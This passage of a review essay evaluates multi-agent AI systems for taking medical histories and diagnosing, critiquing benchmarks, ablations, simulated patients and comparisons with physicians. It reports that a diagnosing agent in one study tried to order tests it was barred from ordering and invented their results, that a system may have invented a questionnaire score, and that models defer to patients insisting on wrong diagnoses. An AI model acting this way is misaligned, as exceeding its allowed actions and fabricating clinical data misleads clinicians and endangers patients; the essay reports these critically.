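Their instructions don't require this. During the history they must not propose tests or treatments, but they aren't barred from considering diseases. The orchestrator is instructed to call specialists when a case needs differential diagnosis, and choosing a cardiologist implies that something may be wrong with the heart. The specialists probably do use hypotheses without recording them. Leaving the hypotheses out keeps F free of speculation, but makes it harder to find out why an agent asked a question and whether its search was one-sided.

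Another approach is to state the hypotheses and use them openly. Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *MedClarify*, describe a system that keeps a list of possible diagnoses with a probability for each. It drafts questions that could refute the leading diagnosis, others that could confirm less likely ones, and one that explores more widely. It then asks the question that it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy:

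H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each diagnosis, and the sum runs over the whole list. Suppose that gallstones and reflux are equally likely and are the only candidates. The entropy is then 1 bit. If either answer to a question would make one of them 90% likely, the entropy afterwards will be 0.47 bits, so the question is worth 0.53 bits. (MedClarify modifies the formula so that uncertainty between closely related diseases counts for less.)

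Wong and colleagues tested MedClarify on 469 written cases. When they hid all the categories of clinical information, it was right 5.7 percentage points more often than a version with the same agents but no such calculation. It also asked slightly fewer questions, 8.96 per case versus 9.81. In one case, a 50-year-old man had severe pain in his lower chest. The simpler version asked mostly about the heart and lungs and diagnosed a heart problem. MedClarify asked about vomiting and alcohol, among other things, and correctly diagnosed pancreatitis.

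The simpler version presumably had hypotheses too, since its questions were clearly about particular diseases. The experiment therefore suggests that deliberately testing the alternatives helps, but it doesn't show that an agent needs hypotheses.

Language models generally struggle to find the right questions. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, both with the whole case provided and with only a single opening sentence, after which the model had to question a simulated patient and request tests. Every model was less accurate when it had to gather the information itself, and much of the loss came from failing to ask targeted questions.

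A system can also take a general history first and use hypotheses to choose later questions, as *MeDxAgent* (2026) does to avoid anchoring on weak early guesses. Aegle takes a general history but has no later round of questions based on an explicit list of diagnoses.

### Diagnostic accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested Aegle on two sets of cases. ClinicalBench contains 1,500 cases from the records of leading Chinese hospitals, covering 24 departments and 150 diseases. According to *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026), ClinicalBench's makers wanted to avoid cases that might be in models' training data. DeepSeek-V3.2 was released more than a year after ClinicalBench, so its training data may include some of the cases, but that would have helped all the systems that use it. The other set, RAPID-IPN, covers 322 patients with abdominal pain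 from a single hospital in eastern China.

Only ClinicalBench has standard labels for the correct diagnoses, so all the accuracy figures come from it. The original benchmark gives models the patient's history, but here each system had to obtain it by questioning a simulated patient.

The comparison included two ways of prompting a single model. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out its reasoning before it answers. Tree-of-thoughts prompting has the model explore several lines of reasoning and compare them. The other two systems, MedAgents and MDAgents, use several agents.

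| System, all on DeepSeek-V3.2 | Correct diagnoses | Reasoning score of notes | Format score of notes | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 25.60% | 50.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 |
| Step-by-step prompting | 39.60% | 64.7 | 60.3 | 6.4 |
| Tree of thoughts | 38.00% | 66.5 | 62.3 | 7.4 |
| MedAgents | 39.20% | 59.9 | 54.5 | 7.0 |
| MDAgents | 25.73% | 68.4 | 56.5 | 6.6 |
| Aegle | 46.93% | 72.8 | 63.0 | 10.2 |

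Aegle beat the plain model by 21.3 percentage points, but a single model with step-by-step prompting achieved 14.0 of those points, about two-thirds of the gain. Out of 1,500 patients, the plain model would get about 384 right, the prompted model 594 and Aegle 704. The gap of 110 patients between Aegle and the prompted model is the relevant one for deciding whether the extra agents are worthwhile. It is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of cases.

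The gap in accuracy may not come from using multiple agents. Aegle also had a structured record, a list of fields to fill and longer conversations than the prompted model. Longer conversations alone don't explain the gap, since the plain model had the longest conversations and was the least accurate. A fairer comparison would be with a single prompted model that had Aegle's record and stopping rule, but Chen and colleagues report no accuracy figure for such a system.

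Neither of the other multi-agent systems was designed to interview patients. *MedAgents* (Tang, Zou and colleagues, 2023) was built to answer medical exam questions that already contain all the facts. Agents in different specialties analyse the question and the answer options, and the system summarizes their analyses in a report. The agents then vote on the report, and the system revises it until they all approve or it reaches its limit on attempts.

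On one set of exam questions, step-by-step prompting scored 55%. Adding the specialists' analyses raised the score to 62%, then adding the report raised it to 65%, and adding the voting raised it to 67%. When Tang and colleagues removed the least relevant specialists, accuracy on the same type of question rose from 63.8% to 66.2%, which supports Aegle's policy of calling only the specialists it needs.

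*MDAgents* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) first checks how complex a question is. It sends simple questions to a single agent, harder ones to a team that discusses them, and the hardest to a series of teams that write reports for one another. The system did best on seven of the ten benchmarks in its own paper, but it barely beat the plain model in the test of Aegle.

MDAgents' result of 25.73% may partly reflect how Chen and colleagues adapted it. They describe it as calling a fixed set of experts at every turn, although its main idea is to vary the team with the difficulty of the case. The result is therefore weak evidence against the original design.

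### The quality of the notes

Chen and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o mini, to score the notes on reasoning and format. The reasoning score, called IDEA, measures how complete the history, diagnosis and plan are and how well they fit together. The format score measures how well the note follows SOAP standards. Aegle scored 6.3 points higher than tree-of-thoughts prompting on reasoning but only 0.7 points higher on format. For the patients with abdominal pain, it scored 3.9 points higher on reasoning and practically the same on format.

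Some of the format score may reflect what the agents were told to write. The scoring guide awards up to 17 of its 100 points for covering risk factors, complications, whether the patient follows treatment, and family support, all of which Aegle's instructions require. Chen and colleagues used the same scoring prompts for every system, but they don't specify whether the other systems had the same instructions for writing the note.

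The researchers ran ablations, removing one component at a time to find out which ones matter. The table shows how each removal changed the results on ClinicalBench.

| Change to Aegle | Reasoning score | Format score | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No structured record | −22.3 | −24.4 | +10.3 |
| Questions from a fixed template | −16.1 | −12.1 | +23.8 |
| Specialists no longer reason independently | −12.3 | −13.3 | −1.6 |
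| No flexible choice of specialists | −4.4 | −1.0 | −1.5 |

Note quality fell most when the structured record was removed. This is partly expected, because a system without separate fields for the parts of a SOAP note will tend to score worse on following the SOAP format. Removing independent reasoning had a smaller but still substantial effect. The results for abdominal pain followed a similar pattern.

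These are all changes in the quality of the notes, which can be a poor guide to whether the diagnosis is right. MDAgents had the second-best reasoning score in the comparison, 18 points above the plain model's, but the two made almost the same number of correct diagnoses. Chen and colleagues don't report how the ablations affected accuracy, so we don't know whether independent specialists account for any of Aegle's lead over the prompted model.

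Aegle also used its team less than the design suggests. It called an average of 1.42 specialists per round, so many rounds can't have had a second specialist who might disagree.

### How far the tests can be trusted

Comparison with physicians' scores reduces the concern about using a language model as judge, at least for the notes. Licensed physicians scored 150 notes from each set of cases using the judge's criteria. The correlation between their scores and the judge's ranged from 0.63 for readability to 0.86 for reasoning, where 1 would mean perfect agreement on the relative quality of the notes.

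But these notes all came from three single models, not from Aegle. Adding a constant bonus also doesn't change a correlation, so this check would not detect whether the judge gave every note with Aegle's layout five extra points. Five points is most of Aegle's lead over tree of thoughts on the reasoning score.

The judge also scored the conversations, but the physicians did not check those scores. It gave Aegle 5.00 out of 5 for the speed and tone of its speech, although the agents exchanged only text. Nearly all the other systems scored above 4.8. These scores are weak evidence of how a patient would experience the interview.

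The simulated patients are a more serious limitation. Each has the full case and instructions to answer only from it, whereas real patients may misremember, wander off the subject or misunderstand the question. The cases also come from notes that physicians had already written. If a physician never asked about dark urine, the simulated patient can't report it, even if Aegle asks. The test can therefore show whether Aegle recovers facts that a physician recorded, but not whether it finds facts that a physician missed, which is what it was built to do.

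The simulated patient can also read out test results when the system asks for them, which in some cases gives away much of the answer. Chen and colleagues describe a 73-year-old man whose biopsy had confirmed prostate cancer two months earlier, so Aegle could learn the diagnosis by asking about past tests. Asking about them is useful, but a patient with a new complaint would have no biopsy result to report. Ravenda and colleagues limit this problem by giving the patient's story, the test results and the correct diagnosis to separate agents, so that the simulated patient knows only what a patient could plausibly report.

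The same case raises doubts about how the researchers counted missing facts. They list 13 pieces of key evidence and credit only Aegle with mentioning the man's score on a standard questionnaire about urinary symptoms, but the printed case contains no such score. Aegle may only have noted that the questionnaire was needed, or it may have invented a result. Either way, the other systems lose credit for omitting something they could not have found in the printed case.

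None of the tests measured anchoring. Chen and colleagues conclude that Aegle mitigates cognitive biases, but they never tested it with a misleading first clue or changed the order of the facts. They also didn't compare Aegle with physicians, or with physicians who had Aegle's help. An accuracy of 46.93% might be excellent or poor for these patients, depending on how accurate a physician would be with the same conversation.

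Chen and colleagues acknowledge that calling several agents adds delay and cost, and that the specialists often repeat one another. They don't report how long the delays are. A few extra seconds per reply would matter little if patients used the system at home before the visit, but would be awkward during a 13-minute appointment.

Four of the ten authors list an affiliation with Hangzhou Pujian Medical Technology, which also supported the work. This makes independent replication more valuable, though it doesn't invalidate the results. Other researchers can repeat the ClinicalBench tests because the code is public, but not the abdominal-pain tests, because the hospital's data can't be released under privacy rules.

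### Dividing the history by task

Agents can also divide the work by task instead of by medical specialty. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) take this approach to the history in *From Passive to Proactive* and leave the diagnosis to the physician. Their system has four tasks, which are to choose a hospital department for the patient, ask about the present illness, ask about past history, and write a short statement of the main complaint. It divides the first three into 13 smaller tasks, such as finding out how the illness began or whether the patient has allergies.

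After each answer, one agent updates the record and another scores how complete each unfinished task is, from 0 to 1. A task is finished when it scores at least 0.85. A controller then picks the next task, and two more agents prepare and write the question.

Yu and colleagues tested the system with simulated patients based on 1,372 Chinese medical records. It chose the right main department for 87.0% of them and the right subdivision for 80.5%. It completed 98.2% of the tasks when the controller chose the order and 93.1% when the order was fixed. The department figures may be somewhat too high because, when preparing the records, the researchers automatically kept those on which their own triage model agreed with the original department and had medical professionals check the rest.

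Eighteen physicians also rated 40 samples and gave the parts of the record average scores between 4.48 and 4.69 out of 5. They saw only five of the 20 turns in each conversation, so they could not easily notice what the record left out. They may also have missed errors. In one published excerpt, the system asks a patient what happened when the neck pain began half a month ago, and the patient describes a sudden cramp "that night". The record dates the cramp to one day ago. The physicians still gave the record 4.67 for the present illness, although the rest of the conversation may have explained the date.

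Yu and colleagues did not compare their system with clinicians or other intake systems, so their results can't show whether dividing the history by task works better than dividing it by specialty. It might work better for the woman with stomach pain, because one of the 13 tasks covers sleep, appetite, weight, and bowel and bladder function, whatever the complaint. A routine question about her bladder could lead her to mention the dark urine even if no agent had identified gallstones as a possible cause.

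## Which parts of a multi-agent design improve diagnosis

A multi-agent system can outperform a single model for reasons unrelated to having several agents. It may have better instructions, ask more questions, or use more computing time. When Chen and colleagues removed Aegle's parts one at a time, they reported only how the notes and the length of the conversations changed. To find out which parts improve diagnosis, researchers have to count correct diagnoses with and without each part.

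*MeDxAgent*, a June 2026 paper from Microsoft Research India and two other institutions, uses 4,421 written cases to examine which parts of a multi-agent system of the same name improve diagnosis.

### Building a system one part at a time

The cases come from exam questions, vignettes and journal case reports. A simulated patient answers only from the case text and says "I don't know" if the text has no answer. After each reply, the system lists three candidate diagnoses with a confidence score for each. The interview ends when a candidate reaches 95% confidence, or after 20 turns.

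In the baseline version, one agent asks the questions and another makes the diagnoses. Both run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers first changed the questioning agent's instructions to tell it how many turns it had left and require it to ask for age and sex at the start. Their next change was to show this agent the list of candidate diagnoses from turn 10 onward and require it to ask whatever would best tell them apart.

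Finally, they added four components. A summarizer rewrites the conversation as a case summary. A panel of nine specialists and a general physician proposes diagnoses, and a selector picks three of them. A lookup tool matches the patient's symptoms to diseases in a medical database. An evidence-gap agent lists facts still missing.

| Version, all on GPT-4o | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 47.1% |
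| With the two new instructions | 51.7% |
| With steering from turn 10 as well | 52.8% |
| With the summarizer as well | 54.9% |
| With all four components (MeDxAgent) | 57.4% |
| Model sees the whole case at once | 66.8% |

Of the 10.3 points gained, 5.7 came before the researchers added any of the four components. The other 4.6 came from two instructions that a single model could follow just as well. Asking for age first noticeably helped with children. In 39 cases where age was decisive, the baseline had assumed the patient was an adult and missed the disease.

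The full system made up about half the difference in score between the baseline and a model that sees the whole case. Some of this gain must come from making better use of the facts, because on one set of 200 cases the system scored 66.5%, slightly more than the 65.5% GPT-4o achieved with all the facts. Making up half the difference therefore doesn't mean the system recovered half the missing facts.

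### When hypotheses start to steer the questions

The most striking result concerns timing. The researchers kept the steering instruction the same and changed only the turn at which it took effect.

| Candidate diagnoses steer the questions | Correct diagnoses | Share of turns answered "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 51.7% | 59.2% |
| From turn 10 | 52.8% | 60.0% |
| From turn 5 | 50.4% | 60.9% |
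| From turn 2 | 34.7% | 68.7% |

At turn 2 the system knows little more than the main complaint, the age and the sex. For the 62-year-old woman with stomach pain, it might list reflux, an ulcer and irritable bowel syndrome. It would then ask about burning, coffee and bowel habits to distinguish between the three. It updates the list after every answer, but its questions are all about diseases already on the list, so gallstones may never be added. If the system waits until turn 10 to make the list, it has the answers to nine general questions, and the list is more likely to include the right disease. The researchers attribute the loss from starting at turn 2 to anchoring on weak guesses.

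Anchoring may not be the whole explanation, because the steering instructions also differ from the ordinary ones in other ways. Under the ordinary instructions printed in the paper, the agent should avoid tunnel vision by exploring different clinical areas, and change the subject if the patient keeps saying "I don't know". The steering instructions contain neither rule and put more emphasis on test results. An agent that follows them from turn 2 may waste many of its questions on scans the case text doesn't mention. Different wording might make early steering less harmful. For example, MedClarify also chooses questions based on its hypotheses, but it is designed to consider alternatives to its leading diagnosis.

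The paper reports a strong correlation (−0.79) between the share of "I don't know" answers and accuracy across 15 versions of the system. That correlation depends almost entirely on the version that steers from turn 2. Without it, the correlation is about −0.25, so how often a version gets an answer is a poor predictor of its accuracy.

In an ordinary clinic, the best time to start steering might be before the tenth question, so the result doesn't show that physicians should wait until then to think about diagnoses. In the primary care encounters described in the first section, physicians had usually thought of the right diagnosis after hearing the chief complaint. A first guess is much more likely to be wrong in these 4,421 cases, because more than half of the disease labels are for rare diseases, which affect fewer than one person in 2,000.

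### Components that did harm on their own

The researchers tested each of the four components by adding it alone to the version that scored 52.8% and by removing it from the full system, which scored 57.4%.

| Component | Accuracy when added alone | Accuracy when removed from the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizer | 54.9% | 54.4% |
| Specialist panel | 51.1% | 55.7% |
| Disease lookup | 51.7% | 56.0% |
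| Evidence-gap agent | 50.6% | 55.5% |

The summarizer helped the most in both tests, although it adds no medical viewpoint and collects no facts. The researchers suggest that language models diagnose better from text that resembles a written case because they learn medicine mainly from such cases.

The specialist panel is the component most like a multidisciplinary team, and on its own it lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. According to the researchers, several specialists would name the same disease, their agreement raised the system's confidence, and the interview ended too soon. This is a danger when the specialists are copies of one model and share its mistakes.

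However, the panel shortened interviews only from 16.0 turns to 15.3 on average. Elsewhere in the study, forcing every interview to run for all 20 turns made no difference to accuracy, so losing less than one turn is unlikely to explain the whole decline, unless the panel cut short the interviews that most needed more questions. The researchers give the same explanation for the disease lookup, but it doesn't fit, because interviews with the lookup were slightly longer than those without it. A simpler possibility is that both components suggested wrong diseases and the selector sometimes chose them.

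Adding the evidence-gap agent lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, even though the system obtained more information with it. The researchers think the agent mostly looked for facts that would confirm the leading diagnosis, a pattern familiar from studies of physicians. If that diagnosis was wrong, the system gathered more and more detail in support of the wrong disease. For example, with reflux at the top of the list, such an agent would report that nobody had yet asked whether the woman's pain gets worse when she lies down.

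The full system and the evidence-gap agent alone each got about eight informative replies per case, but the full system was right 57.4% of the time and the agent alone 50.6%. Either the full system asked more useful questions or it interpreted the replies better, and the researchers' explanation includes both. The summarizer gives the panel a clearer case to work from, the panel and the lookup suggest a wider range of diseases, and the evidence-gap agent then looks for facts that distinguish between them. The system also became less confident, so 89% of interviews ran for the full 20 turns.

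This account is plausible, but the researchers devised it after seeing the results. They did show that a component can look useless in one design and help in another. Someone who tested each component alone would have kept only the summarizer.

The full system improved accuracy by 11.9 points for rare diseases but only 4.8 points for common ones, which are what most patients at a first outpatient visit have.

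### The same design on other models

The researchers ran the same system on xAI's Grok-4.1 and on DeepSeek-V3.2, the model that Aegle uses. The table shows how many percentage points each stage added to the average score across the collection's five sets of cases, with each set weighted equally.

| Backbone model | Two new instructions | Steering from turn 10 | Four components | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
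| GPT-4o | +4.6 | +1.1 | +4.6 | +10.3 |
| Grok-4.1 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +1.0 | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.1 | +3.2 | −0.1 | +3.0 |

The paper describes the full system as the strongest version on every model. On DeepSeek, though, the four components added nothing on average, and the whole gain came from steering the questions late.

One set of cases, 988 published reports from the medical database PubMed, explains part of the difference. The full system did worse than the baseline on these cases with both newer models, falling from 69.4% to 63.8% on Grok and from 65.8% to 60.5% on DeepSeek. On GPT-4o it rose from 60.9% to 66.6%. All three models correctly diagnosed about 92% of these cases when they saw the full text, far more than in the other sets, and the researchers acknowledge that the reports may have been in the models' training data. If so, a model might recognise a report from its details,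 and a summary could remove those details, though this is speculation. Either way, the PubMed cases are a poor test of reasoning. Without them, the four components add 2.2 points on Grok and 1.2 on DeepSeek.

GPT-4o probably gained more because the researchers developed the design on it, choosing the best version at each stage from its scores on these same cases. They didn't adjust the instructions for the other models. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o had more room to improve, but DeepSeek had nearly as much. DeepSeek's baseline was 17.8 points below its score with the whole case, compared with 19.7 for GPT-4o, and it closed only a sixth of its gap. A clinic that changes its backbone model can't assume that the same components will still help.

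### A devil's advocate and 16 known errors

Some systems try to counter anchoring by assigning one agent to disagree. In an early test, Ke, Yang and colleagues (*Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations*, 2024) collected 15 published case reports in which the physicians blamed a misdiagnosis on cognitive bias, and added one unpublished case from a colleague's experience. The agents ran on GPT-4 Turbo and received only the information available before the original misdiagnosis.

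An agent in the role of a junior doctor made a first diagnosis. A second junior doctor acted as devil's advocate, pointing out findings that didn't fit and suggesting alternatives. In the most successful version, a senior doctor also asked which biases might be at work, and a recorder summarized the discussion. The first agent then gave its most probable diagnosis and one alternative.

Each version was tested in 80 runs (16 cases, five times each), and the first agent was wrong before discussion in every run. After discussion, one of its two answers was correct in 64% of runs with only the devil's advocate and recorder, 69% with a subject expert added, and 76% with the senior doctor instead of the expert.

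In one case, a young woman had sudden, sharp pain on the left side of her chest, and the notes recorded nothing acute on her X-ray. The first agent diagnosed a pulmonary embolism. After the discussion with the senior doctor, the agents concluded in all five runs that she had a collapsed lung, which meant doubting the X-ray report.

The starting score of 0% makes the improvement look larger than it was. Ke and colleagues had instructed the first agent to make swift assumptions, so the discussion corrected haste that they had introduced themselves. The agent also had one chance to give the right diagnosis before the discussion and two after it.

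A more basic problem is that in every test case, physicians had already made the obvious diagnosis and it had turned out to be wrong. A devil's advocate agent that objects to everything will do well on such cases. To learn whether it helps in general, researchers would need to include patients whose first diagnosis was right, as it is for most people diagnosed with heartburn, and count how often the agents abandon the correct diagnosis.

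The answers may also have been in GPT-4 Turbo's training data, which ran to April 2023. Of the 15 published reports, 11 had appeared by the end of 2022. A first score of zero doesn't rule this out, because an agent told to jump to conclusions might not use what it has learned. Including an unpublished case was sensible, but one case is too few to show whether the training data affected the results.

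The comparison between versions is also weak, because the gap between 64% and 76% is ten runs, equivalent to two patients, and repeated runs of the same case aren't independent. Sixteen cases are also too few to show much about how the agents compare with human doctors. Three doctors who read the same cases gave the right diagnosis as their first choice 27% of the time, and as either their first choice or an alternative 48% of the time.

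### Five roles and repeated attempts

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which also includes an agent whose job is to disagree. One language model plays all five roles on a panel. Dr. Hypothesis lists the three most likely diseases with their probabilities. Dr. Test-Chooser picks the tests that would best distinguish them. Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it. Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests, and Dr. Checklist looks for inconsistencies. After debating, the panel asks a question, orders tests or gives its diagnosis.

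The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The panel starts with two or three sentences about the patient and requests everything else from a "gatekeeper", a language model that has access to the full case. The table shows results with o3, an OpenAI model from 2025.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
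|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a spending limit | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel without a limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels, results combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| Physicians (56 of the cases) | 19.9% | $2,963 |

With o3, the panel's main effect was to cut the cost of tests by 40% compared with o3 alone. It also diagnosed about ten more of the 304 patients, but that difference was not statistically significant. The panel raised accuracy more on weaker models, and the average gain across all the models was 11 points. Similarly, MeDxAgent's gains were smaller on the two newer models.

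Accuracy with o3 rose significantly only when the researchers ran several panels separately and had another panel choose among their diagnoses. This resembles pooling the opinions of physicians who haven't spoken to each other. The gain may not require five roles, since several plain copies of o3 could also work separately and pool their answers. Nori and colleagues don't report a comparison with that simpler design. They also don't report results with one role removed, so Dr. Challenger's contribution is unknown.

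Nori and colleagues read through cases in which the panel and o3 disagreed. In one, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had become intoxicated. Working alone, o3 fixed on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other things, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered what poisons a patient could find in a hospital and asked whether he had drunk hand sanitizer. He had, and the workup cost $795. They conclude from such cases that o3 seemed to anchor and that the panel looked for contradicting evidence. The example is a good one, and the key step was a question about history rather than a medical test. But picking out disagreements and interpreting them afterwards does not test for anchoring.

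### How the physicians were tested

The physicians' 19.9% accuracy attracted much of the attention. The best of the 21 got 41% right. All were generalists in the United States or Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. They typed their questions into a chat window and spent an average of 11.8 minutes per case. They could not use search engines or other online sources because the published answers were online. They also had no colleagues or specialists to consult.

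A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026. In it, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the complex cases, compared with 36% for generalists who could consult reference material, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). In *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, the physician Yusuf Yeşil gives a range of 22% to 36% for the physicians and argues that most of the system's performance comes from the underlying models. The 2025 figures for o3 support his argument. The higher physician score suggests that access to references helps a good deal.

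A first outpatient visit is very different from these exercises. The journal chose the cases because they were hard and instructive, and none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the researchers couldn't measure how often the system would find a disease in someone who had none. By contrast, most of the patients with abdominal pain in Price and colleagues' study received none of the listed diagnoses. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system also scored 80% on a separate set of emergency department cases. That makes the result less dependent on one journal's cases, but the test was still a simulation.

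The gatekeeper is also easier to question than a patient. It answers in clinical language and doesn't forget anything. If the case doesn't include a test result, it makes up a plausible one. *MeDxAgent* objects that a gatekeeper that knows the diagnosis can give it away through the results it invents. Nori and colleagues had physicians check 508 of its answers, and the physicians found none that revealed the diagnosis. The team had tried having the gatekeeper reply "not available", but this showed the player which questions didn't lead toward the diagnosis. Both methods distort the interview. MeDxAgent's patient says "I don't know" to more than half of the questions, which real patients rarely do.

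### Agents that work in a chain

In Ke's discussions and Microsoft's panels, the agents look at the same case and can correct each other. Other systems pass the work from one agent to the next. If each of three steps is correct 90% of the time, independently, all three are correct only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Voting is more accurate than a single agent if the agents are usually right and their errors are independent.

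*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) studied such chains using the records of 2,400 emergency patients who each had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis. One agent requested examinations and tests, the next judged whether laboratory values were high or low, and the last made the diagnosis. The researchers used half the cases to find the best model for each task, then combined those three models and tested the combination on the other half.

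The chain that used the best model for each task diagnosed 67.7% of patients correctly, compared with 77.4% for the best other chain and 75.6% for the best single model doing all three tasks.

The failure began with the agent that requested tests. It was selected for its score on a measure that rewarded covering the recommended kinds of test with as few tests as possible, and it sometimes stopped before ordering a scan that the diagnosing agent needed. The diagnosing agent wasn't allowed to order tests, but in 165 of 1,190 cases it tried to anyway and then invented the results. The best chain did this in only five cases.

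Bedi and colleagues call this an optimization paradox and attribute it to poor compatibility between the models. Part of the explanation is that they picked the first agent, which was economical but missed things, using a measure that had almost no correlation with diagnostic accuracy (−0.06). Still, the invented results point to a risk in any design that separates collecting facts from using them, as Aegle does when it freezes the record.

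The study says little about history-taking, since each patient's history was already written down when the agents started.

### One agent or many at the same cost

To separate the benefit of several viewpoints from that of more computing, researchers would have to give a single agent as much computing as the team. From turn 10, MeDxAgent calls its language model at least 14 times per turn, once for each of the ten panel members and once each for the summarizer, the selector, the evidence-gap agent and the questioner. The baseline needs two calls. No comparison in the paper gives the baseline the extra calls to use in another way, such as drafting several questions and choosing the best, or making several separate diagnoses and taking the most common.

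However, more computing doesn't necessarily improve diagnosis. The specialist panel uses most of the model calls, but it lowered accuracy when the researchers added it alone. The summarizer uses one call per turn and helped the most.

Bedi and colleagues come closest to comparing costs. They compared each of 26 chains with each of eight single models. The chain was cheaper to run in 76.9% of these comparisons but more accurate in only 52.9%. The best chain beat the best single model by 1.8 percentage points, or 21 patients, but the best of 26 chains will tend to beat the best of eight single models even if the two designs are equally good. The costs also depend on what different companies charge for their models, so the study does not compare the designs at equal computing power.

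A fairer experiment would use the same current model for every system and allow each the same number of questions and the same amount of computing. It would compare a team of agents with different roles, copies of the model with identical instructions that work separately and pool their answers, and a single agent with a good summary and late steering. If the identical copies did as well as the team, the roles would be unnecessary. If the single agent also did as well, a clinic could get the same accuracy from a much simpler system, and a physician who wanted to know why it had asked a question would only need to read one agent's reasoning.

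## How AI agents anchor and agree on wrong diagnoses

A language model can settle on a wrong diagnosis without any other agent's influence, because it bases each reply on the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies. If the woman with stomach pain begins, "I think it's heartburn," the model may answer that this sounds like reflux and ask whether the pain burns. If she says yes, the conversation contains several references to reflux and none to gallstones, which makes another question about reflux more likely. Training may add to the effect, because developers reward replies that people like, and people tend to like agreement. MeDxAgent's accuracy fell sharply when it chose questions based on its early guesses, which is consistent with this explanation.

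Some researchers look for anchoring in ordinary simulated cases. Others introduce a bias, either by having a simulated patient insist on a wrong diagnosis or by writing the bias into the model's instructions. Whether a model follows an instruction to act like a biased doctor may not predict whether it anchors on a patient's first words without that instruction.

### Early answers without any instruction to be biased

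Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025), in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested six models on VivaBench, an exercise based on the oral exams that medical students take. The model reads a short introduction, asks about the history and examination, and gives a provisional diagnosis. It then orders tests and gives a final diagnosis. The cases come from about a thousand published reports.

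The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 17% of the time after the history and examination, and 35% after the tests. When given the whole case at once, it was right 69% of the time. It averaged only 4.4 requests for history or examination findings, and the other models averaged between 1.8 and 4.0.

Chiu and colleagues used a language model to classify the failures by cause. It attributed 348 to poor hypotheses, 291 to premature closure and 90 to inadequate tests. Like the physicians who looked for biases in cases that had ended badly, it was given diagnoses already known to be wrong. The models' confidence is more informative. After the tests, five of the six models were more confident, on average, in the diagnoses they had kept, and the increase depended little on whether those diagnoses were right. Some increase is reasonable, since a test that rules out one disease makes the others more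 likely, but it should be larger for correct diagnoses.

VivaBench can't distinguish anchoring from a failure to ask, because a model that stops early also has fewer facts. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* by giving 11 models all the facts of 1,035 cases, one piece at a time. In one version, the models saw the question and the possible answers at the start and were told to wait until they had enough information. In the other, they saw the question only at the end. When the question came first, more than 55% of first answers came within the first two turns.

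The effect of answering early depended on the model. On the largest set of cases, GPT-5 mini's first answers were right 76.5% of the time, but it corrected many of them and finished at 94.8%. It scored 95.0% when the question came last, so answering early barely lowered its final accuracy. Med42-70B, a model adapted for medicine, nearly always answered before it had received any facts about the patient. It finished at 68.3%, compared with 79.0% when the question came last. This 10.7-point gap is close to a direct measurement of anchoring, because the model received the same facts in both versions.

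GPT-5 mini could recover from a wrong first answer because it received the remaining facts regardless. At intake, a model gets those facts only if somebody asks, so one that stops asking after its first answer will not have the chance to correct itself.

Fang and colleagues also report that laboratory results trigger early answers. GPT-5 mini gave its first answer in the same turn as the results in 75% of cases when they came at turn 2 of 10, but in only 14% when they came at turn 5. This comparison exaggerates the effect because the model had often answered before turn 5. It also appears to rest on only 36 cases, judging from the percentages.

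### A patient who insists on the wrong diagnosis

*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) used 1,273 questions from a US medical licensing exam, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones. For each question, GPT-4o mini chose the wrong answer a patient might most plausibly believe, then played the patient.

The neutral patient described the case fully. The insistent patient was convinced of the wrong answer, emphasised whatever supported it and played down the rest, though the researchers designed the role to include all relevant facts. The model talked to the patient for three rounds and then chose one of the four answers. The researchers ran every case three times with each of six models, all 2024 versions.

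| Model that interviewed the patient | Neutral patient | Insistent patient | Insistent patient, with the most reliable prompt | Insistent patient, with o1-mini choosing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 78.6% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 69.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 50.0% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 54.0% | 67.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 29.6% | 63.7% |
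| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 39.8% | 65.8% |

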